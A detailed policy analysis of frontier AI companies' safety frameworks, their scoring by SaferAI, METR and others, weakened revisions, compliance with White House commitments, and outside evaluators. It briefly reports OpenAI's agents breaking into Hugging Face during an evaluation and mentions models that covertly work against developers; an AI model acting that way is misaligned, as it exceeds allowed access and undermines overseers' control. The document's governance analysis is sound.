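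One criterion requires a company to describe, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75 percent for listing the catastrophic outcomes it aims to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50 percent because it gives a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing comparable for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and got 10 percent.

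Overall, Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24 percent, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

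The scores are low partly because SaferAI chose an aspirational standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, so comparing companies is more informative. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each of those provisions was acceptable to at least one company, so impossible promises can't explain the whole gap. It is less clear that one company could accept them all. Sixteen of the 65 best scores went to companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and a company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by promising a lot.

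The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions from all the frameworks combined would score 75 percent and the median framework scores 20. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50 percent for explaining how the company decides whether to release a model. Far fewer make anyone responsible for challenging those decisions. Only Anthropic describes in any detail a senior officer responsible for these risks, and only OpenAI and Naver scored well for a board committee that oversees them. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit. G42 and Anthropic promise regular outside audits of compliance, but Anthropic limits its audits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

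The frameworks often name who decides, but most of those named are executives with a stake in the launch. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework left the "ultimate determination" to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and may do so without the company's Safety Advisory Group.

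SaferAI measured whether a framework's text contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could score well for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything or ignored it. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report of test results, although its framework promised to share such results. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts safety research and model cards, Google DeepMind scored 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

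METR made a simpler comparison, recording only whether each framework contains a given element. All twelve describe protections for deployed models and some form of accountability. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine have capability thresholds, nine say when or how often the company will run tests, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. All twelve also describe a way of updating the framework, but only eight have conditions for halting development.

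Even those conditions are weaker than one would expect from the count. On SaferAI's criterion for a clear policy of halting development, no company scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 or less. xAI was among the four that scored 50, which seems generous for a promise that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

### The terms at five companies

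The five leading developers all state some condition for acting, but they use different kinds of conditions. The terms below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are those that SaferAI and METR compared, from versions published in 2025. OpenAI's come mainly from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic has two rows because its policy changed so much. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 revision as the policy's most significant so far. The latest version in Zhu's list and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) both date from July 2026.

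| Company and version | Trigger | Required safeguard | Pause commitment | Who decides | Competitors' conduct | Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Capability thresholds, such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making biological weapons | The standard set for that threshold | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw deployed ones as a last resort | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Might lower safeguards if another developer lacks equivalent ones | Board approves; Long-Term Benefit Trust consulted |
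| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | No single tripwire; Risk Reports instead | Goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap | No unilateral pause | The Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports and approves the reviewers | An appendix of commitments related to competitors | Public changelog |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: during development too | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership, on advice; the board can reverse it | May lower safeguards on three conditions | Change log; no notice period in the main text |
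| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Recommended security levels; deployment measures it "may include" | Some halting conditions, which SaferAI scored at 25% or less | An "appropriate governance function" | May weigh added risk relative to competitors | Governance bodies review updates |
| Meta (2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | At the critical level, access for a few experts only | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | A leadership team | "Uniquely" takes rivals' models into account | Updates after observing deployed models |
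| xAI (August 2025) | Quantitative thresholds it "may utilize" | Refusals and monitoring, with no link to capability levels | "May" shut a system down temporarily | Unclear; SaferAI scored the decision rules at 10% | Not among the clauses SaferAI discusses | Has an update provision |

In April 2026, Anthropic gave powers over outside review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's board with some oversight of the company. These powers may make the Risk Reports more reliable, but they differ from the power to veto a launch.

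OpenAI's row may soon be out of date. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. Two weeks later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still cited the framework by linking to the April 2025 announcement. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its practices from training to deployment, but it does not appear to have reissued the framework by then.

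In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The newer document has a section on how the company updates and approves it, which the main text of the Preparedness Framework lacks.

### A firm clause and a discretionary one

OpenAI's rule for a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity is one of the firmest clauses in any of these documents. The company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

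"Halt" is an instruction, with no qualifier such as "may" or "where appropriate". An outsider who learned that a model had reached the Critical level, and that OpenAI had no standard for such models, could predict that work would stop and fairly call it a breach if work continued. Few sentences in the twelve frameworks let outsiders do this.

On its plain wording, the framework lets OpenAI end the halt once it has "specified" adequate safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. Another part of the framework narrows this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI both sets that standard and judges whether it has met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, praised the document's clearer structure but objected that it gives no required level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

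"Further development" is ambiguous as well. It could mean work on the model that crossed the threshold or on every model of similar ability. SaferAI also points out that the commitment to halt does not cover withdrawing a model that people already use.

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI gives no number for "many". Its Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Two outsiders with the same results could therefore disagree about whether the halt applied. This falls short of the UK government's 2023 advice that observers with the same information should agree.

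Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, and OpenAI included a section on the safeguards for critical capabilities in the same announcement. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. The release does not show that OpenAI broke the clause, because the halt ends once the company has specified the safeguards. It would still have surprised anyone who had read the clause as a promise to keep Critical models in the laboratory.

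The discretionary clause is in the same framework, under "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability. It may do so only if all three of these conditions hold:

- In OpenAI's assessment, the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
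- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

From this, an outsider could predict that OpenAI will not use the clause until a rival has acted, and that it will admit to using it. The outsider could also predict a minimum level of protection, since OpenAI's protections must remain better than the rival's.

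The rest of the clause is much harder to predict. "Could" leaves OpenAI free to do nothing, and "accordingly" doesn't specify how far it would lower its safeguards. OpenAI decides what counts as rigorous confirmation, comparable safeguards and a meaningful increase in risk. The clause does not require OpenAI to acknowledge the change before making it, or to restore the old safeguards if the rival improves its own. A bank using the model, or an official who wanted to know how well OpenAI would protect the model next year, would have to guess both what OpenAI would decide and what its rivals would do.

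### When a rival releases without safeguards

Clauses like OpenAI's are common, though OpenAI's is unusually detailed. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic wrote that if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a provision in version 3.0 of its framework that lets it consider how much risk a release adds relative to competitors.

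Meta's definition of the threshold has a similar effect. If a rival's model can already help someone carry out an attack, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable it, so the critical level may never apply. Meta would not have to announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, because it would still be following its framework as written.

The companies' main argument is that safeguards achieve less when an attacker can go elsewhere. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected release raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. SaferAI reports that the Frontier Model Forum has also made a commercial argument, warning that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive gave much the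 same reason for dropping the unilateral pause in February 2026, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics object that these clauses tie every company's standards to those of the least careful one. SaferAI cites researchers who fear that if one company lowers its safeguards, it will lower the baseline for the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to get dangerous help, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 percent. OpenAI's third condition would let the company drop to 61 percent. If the rival then fell to 30, the company could fall to 31. The condition would keep the company's safeguards stronger than the rival's, but it wouldn't stop either company from weakening them. OpenAI's first condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, might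 stop this decline earlier. But it is the vaguest of the three, and several companies could each increase risk by an amount that looked negligible on its own.

The marginal-risk argument is fairly good for misuse, because a terrorist who can get the same advice from an unprotected model gains little when a second company weakens its safeguards. The argument is much weaker for a model that acts harmfully of its own accord, because one company's uncontrolled system doesn't make another's less dangerous. Yet OpenAI's clause applies the same terms to all its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where part of the concern in the framework is keeping human control.

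Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The three conditions, including public acknowledgement, do not apply to that step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient without anyone formally invoking the marginal-risk clause.

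Company A's conditional promise in the race showed B what it would lose by racing. A clause that merely permits lower safeguards gives rivals no clear warning of what will follow if they race, so it gives them little reason to hold back.

### How the promises have changed

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, which allowed it to compare the texts before and after. SaferAI found several changes that made the commitments weaker or less specific, without a clear justification:

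| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test the safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research: for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
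| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" through further testing | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's changes would make it harder to catch the company breaking its word, lowering *q*, the chance of detection in the earlier example. Anyone with the right data could dispute whether research had doubled in speed, but the revised wording, "substantially", is too vague to leave much to dispute.

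xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The timing looks bad, though the draft was not a promise and xAI may have had a good technical reason for the change. But both xAI and Google had agreed at Seoul to publish their reasons when they changed their approach, and SaferAI found no change log or rationale with these revisions.

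As SaferAI acknowledges, a company might simplify its public framework while tightening its practice, so the wording is limited evidence of what the company does. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was also the only one of the twelve frameworks to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

The argument for revising frameworks is that companies learn. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite came with a change log that gave its reasons, some of which are hard to fault. For instance, the company removed its "low" and "medium" risk levels because they played no part in its decisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk.

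OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion from its tracked risks are more debatable. The first version of its framework set a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In 2025 the company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, arguing that the need for wider solutions does not excuse the company from doing its part. OpenAI at least said what it had removed and why, so readers can dispute its reasons, whereas three councils disappeared from Google DeepMind's text without a similar explanation.

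An explanation makes a revision easier to judge, but it doesn't keep the old promise in force. SaferAI contrasts the unexplained changes with Anthropic's version 3.0, which removed the unilateral pause and came with extensive public reasoning. That reasoning is valuable to officials trying to learn how self-regulation works, but it changed nothing for anyone who had relied on the pause. In the forum debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant distinguished between two complaints that critics had conflated: that the old policy had been unclear about when Anthropic would pause, and that Anthropic might change the policy. The participant thought the old text had been perfectly clear, but even a clear policy can leave a company free to change it.

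Whether a company can change a threshold in time to release a particular model depends on its framework's amendment rules, which set few limits. Anthropic's version 2.2 at least required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's framework refers to governance bodies without naming them. OpenAI's lets the Safety Advisory Group recommend updates, but its main text has no waiting period and no rule that protects a model already in training from a change in its threshold. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. This was a forecast, so the company broke no promise when Astra apparently reached that level before the update. But it also means that OpenAI has been rewriting the rules for Critical models while it has such models in use.

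## How many promises companies can show they kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on whether AI companies did what they promised. Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper scored all sixteen on the evidence they had published by 31 December 2024.

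The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what a company had published itself, so leaks and press reports did not affect its score.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, or four of the 30 indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 percent in one version of the paper and 53 percent in another. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum were the top six and averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

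| Commitment | Average | Most often met | Least often met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content | 92% | Marking images (15 of 16) | Marking audio (14) |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Capabilities (16) | Safety evaluations; adversarial tests (5 each) |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Safety research (12) | Empowering trust and safety teams (2) |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Joining a forum (16) | Sharing with government (2) |
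| Test models with red teams | 35% | External red teams (8) | Covering all the listed risks (2) |
| Address society's challenges | 35% | Supporting research (9) | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |
| Let outsiders report flaws | 34% | Adding AI to an existing bounty programme (7) | Setting up a new one (4) |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Cybersecurity for weights (4 or 5) | Detecting insider threats (1 or 2) |

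The 92 percent score for marking content is inflated because eight of the companies had no models that produced sound or images, so they got full marks for a promise that did not apply to them. The other eight averaged 84 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment. The two figures for model weights differ because of Palantir, which does not develop frontier models. The lower figure gives Palantir a zero, and the higher one gives it full marks by default.

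### What a zero means

One indicator on model weights comes from a promise to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". Wang and colleagues gave the point only to companies that had published evidence that they restricted access to the weights themselves. Limits on access to code or data did not count.

OpenAI got the point because it had described AccessManager, a service that controls employees' access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Cohere had written that only employees who needed its cloud infrastructure for their role could use it, but it got a zero because cloud infrastructure is not the same as weights. IBM also got a zero because, although it sold access controls to customers, it had not clearly disclosed that it used them for its own Granite models. The researchers found nothing relevant for Adobe or Apple.

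Anthropic's zero is the most instructive because the company almost certainly does restrict who may handle its weights. It had announced that it was introducing two-party control specifically to protect them, so that nobody could act alone, and this helped it earn the separate point for cybersecurity. But it had described its tools for managing access without specifying that they covered the weights, so it did not get the point for restricting access.

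A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken the promise, kept it without telling anyone, or published evidence that the researchers missed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so silence about the others was not itself a breach. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to describe in detail how they protect model weights, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each indicator on weights, at least one company had published enough evidence.

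Some companies could also argue that the promises did not yet apply to their models. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, including GPT-4, and the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. But Wang and colleagues scored whatever flagship model each company had at the end of 2024.

A point does not prove compliance either. OpenAI got both points for bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) on the grounds that its programme covered problems with its models. But a year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch, had found that the programme excluded such problems, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He also thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, because the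 wording was loose enough for weak measures to count.

The scoring can also make a kept promise look half kept. Companies had promised either to set up bounties or to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator, so Google, which chose the second, scored 50 percent. If either option had been enough for full marks, as the White House text implies, the average for this commitment would be 50 percent instead of 34 percent.

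### What companies would have done anyway

A company could get a perfect score without the promise having changed its behavior. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, but they would have done so anyway to sell the models. The researchers also looked for actions from the beginning of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments more closely.

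The study can't show what the promises achieved, because it has no scores for the same companies before they signed or for similar companies that never signed. The sixteenth company, Apple, signed a year late and scored very badly, but it is a poor substitute for a comparison group because it had only five months to publish its evidence.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 provide somewhat better evidence because they had a deadline for publishing a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, gives that deadline as 10 February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen companies have published a framework. At most ten had done so by the deadline, when xAI had only a draft. The six without one are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

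Magic and NVIDIA account for the other two frameworks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues counted twelve in May 2025 (*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*), and the total has not risen since. The companies that missed the deadline have apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

Still, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observed in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. The cluster of first versions that February is hard to explain without the deadline. Some of these companies might have published a framework later anyway, perhaps in response to European rules, but the promise seems to have affected at least when they published. Nothing in the White House study shows an effect as clearly.

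A company could meet the deadline with a poor document. The Midas Project found that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise, and it named Meta, xAI and Mistral. Mistral had published no framework, but Meta had, so the complaint about Meta must concern what its framework contained or left out.

### Grades for the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses more than whether a framework exists. For the summer edition, a panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Four of the 37 indicators concern frameworks: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible.

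On these four, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI got a D. The Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu) each got a D−, although neither had published a framework. The Institute attributes those two grades largely to regulation in China. DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

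The grades are harder to check than the White House scores. Each panellist decided how much weight to give the evidence, and the Institute publishes only the averages, so outsiders cannot work out what separates a C+ from a B−. Like SaferAI's percentages, the grades also depend heavily on what companies have written. The panel did notice when companies withdrew promises. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and it asks Anthropic to restore its pledge. The White House scores record the evidence at a single date, so they could not have shown these changes.

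### Cost, precision and ease of observation

Companies seem to do best on promises that are easy to keep and easy for outsiders to check. But the promises that are easier to check would score higher even if companies kept all their promises equally well, because outsiders could confirm more of them.

The commitment on public reporting helps separate these effects, because a published report is equally visible whatever it covers. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, and fifteen listed inappropriate uses. Only five published safety evaluations that met the standard, and only five published adversarial test results. Visibility can't explain that difference. Describing capabilities is close to advertising, while a serious test for weapons risks is expensive and may produce an embarrassing result.

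The standard was also higher for safety evaluations, which had to cover severe dangers. IBM and NVIDIA had published some evaluations, but without results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so neither got the point. Part of the difference is therefore due to the scoring.

Information sharing shows a similar pattern. Every company had joined a suitable forum, mostly by becoming a member of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give that institute access to their models for testing. This may be because joining a consortium takes little effort, while letting a government test unreleased models takes staff time and could delay a launch. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not measure these burdens, but it fits both commitments.

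Half of the sixteen companies scored zero on both bug bounty indicators. These zeros are much more likely to be real failures than the zeros on model weights, because a company can protect its weights in secret, but a bounty programme works only if outsiders know about it. However, a few companies did have programmes that the researchers considered too limited or too poorly described.

The precision of a promise only partly explains how many companies could show they had kept it. Detecting insider threats is a fairly precise promise, yet almost no company could show it had done so. Twelve companies got the point for "advancing AI safety research", but only two got it for "empowering trust and safety teams", though both promises are very vague. When a promise is vague, the score depends largely on how strictly the researchers read it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children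 because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies are easier to hold accountable for precise promises. The Seoul promise to publish a framework specified a document and a deadline, so anyone can list the six companies that have not kept it. Nobody could make a similar list for a promise as vague as "advancing privacy".

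The scores may also reflect how much companies write, since the Frontier Model Forum's members include some of the world's largest companies, which have plenty of staff to produce model cards and policy pages.

### Third-party compliance reviews

To find out whether Anthropic limits access to its model weights, someone would have to look at the list of people who can access them. Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside organisation examines whether a company is following its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had already promised reviews of this kind. Homewood and colleagues distinguish them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough.

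The paper sets out options on six questions, including what the reviewer may see and what the public learns, and combines them into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Adds internal procedures and staff interviews | Adds evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
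| Method | The framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
| Public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to any work | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

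The minimalist package would add very little to what Wang and colleagues did with public documents. The reviewer would see no technical records, and the public would not learn whether the company had passed. In the most thorough kind of review, the reviewer would have access to technical systems and could check directly who can reach the model weights. The reviewer could publish the answer without revealing how the protections work, so the usual reason for keeping quiet about security would be much weaker.

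Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for experience with compliance and for handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. They rate evaluation firms such as METR the other way round, and those firms had never carried out a compliance review when the paper appeared. The two stronger packages therefore combine an accounting firm with specialists. At least one of the paper's authors worked for METR, a possible reviewer.

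Homewood and colleagues do not estimate the price of a review. They expect the main burdens to be reviewers' fees, which usually rise with the time spent, and the demands on managers, lawyers and the employees interviewed. Some of these burdens are the same however small the company is, so a review could be too expensive for a small developer. Each additional reviewer also increases the risk of a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files reviewers open and limiting each reviewer's access to what they need.

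A review can also reach the wrong conclusion. Reviewers want to keep their clients, especially when there are only a few large ones, and a firm that also sells the company other services has more to lose by failing it. Employees may hide problems because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a launch. If the framework is vague, the reviewer may have nothing definite to check, and Homewood and colleagues warn that the review could become a box-ticking exercise. They recommend that reviewers list the commitments too unclear to assess, which would be useful to outsiders even if the company passed.

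Companies revise their frameworks so often that an annual reviewer would also have to work out which version applied to each decision. The reviewer might discover a breach months after the model's release. Reviews before each major release would avoid these problems. The paper lists reviews triggered by events as an option, but none of its three packages includes them.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should develop frontier models more slowly. He pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge later that day. The next morning, Berkowitz (2026) cautioned in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it was still unclear whether the companies agreed on what "embedded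 third-party evaluators" meant.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators inside companies because tests of the finished model come too late. Some of the worst dangers, it says, may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use, and outsiders cannot test those by questioning the model. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is an evaluation firm that was preparing to do such work itself, but the argument seems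 right.

An evaluator needs more than access to check whether a company kept its promises. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. If one of those claims were "we followed our framework for this model", the result would be close to a compliance review. However, Apollo focuses on models that covertly work against their developers, and warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

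Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic describes their task as reporting on the risks of building its models, which is closer to an adequacy review than to a check on whether the company kept its promises.

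Security specialists disagreed about how much such a team could achieve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that METR's six researchers could only sample a frontier company's work and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He compared them unfavourably with the resident teams that examine large banks. Both could be right, since a small team might well find serious problems, but finding none would be little evidence about the areas it never reached.

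OpenAI took about a month longer, signing agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms did not provide the employee-level access that Altman had pledged. OpenAI did not mention that earlier pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies had signed on 29 September. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI had met the terms of the accord, which were less strict than the pledge. If he is right, OpenAI has kept to the accord but has not yet fulfilled Altman's pledge.

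Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. While OpenAI was still negotiating these contracts, it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. One of the dismissed employees, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Homewood and colleagues had suggested anonymous reporting channels and private interviews to deal with such fears, and evaluators could ask for both in their contracts. CNBC found that companies and evaluators had yet to settle who would pay for the work and whom the evaluators would report to.

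## What companies did when a commitment became costly

Several decisions from 2025 and 2026 come close to testing whether a company will keep a promise that hurts its business. Anthropic added safeguards to a model in May 2025 because its policy called for them, and OpenAI paused training and shelved a product in 2026. Companies did not keep other promises when doing so threatened a launch, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. The safety frameworks are only one possible explanation for the restraint Anthropic and OpenAI did show, since the companies also faced hacking incidents, lawsuits and angry politicians.

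### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic first activated these protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Looking back in 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy for a pass to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, separate programs that check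 what users ask and what the model answers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

This is fairly good evidence for Karnofsky's idea that promises work by making companies prepare. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and that the policy led its growing staff to see safeguards as a requirement for launch. A company that had promised nothing could have taken the same ambiguous results as grounds to release the model without safeguards.

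But Anthropic also says that it met the standard "at reasonable costs", so this was not a severe test of its commitment. It released the model and the safeguards together, so outsiders cannot tell whether the launch had to wait. Anthropic might also have added the safeguards without a commitment, for fear of contributing to an attack. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards a month later, as its own models approached the "High" level in its framework. This could be because both frameworks worked or because both companies were responding to the same danger.

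Anthropic also changed the policy eight days before the release. On 14 May, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Both open with the same commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, but Version 2.2 narrowed the protection required. The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, objected that outsiders did not know how many employees had such access.

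Anthropic kept its promise partly by changing it just before it applied. The change may have been sensible, since stopping a determined insider is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, but a notice period for amendments would have prevented Anthropic from making it so late.

### OpenAI and Astra

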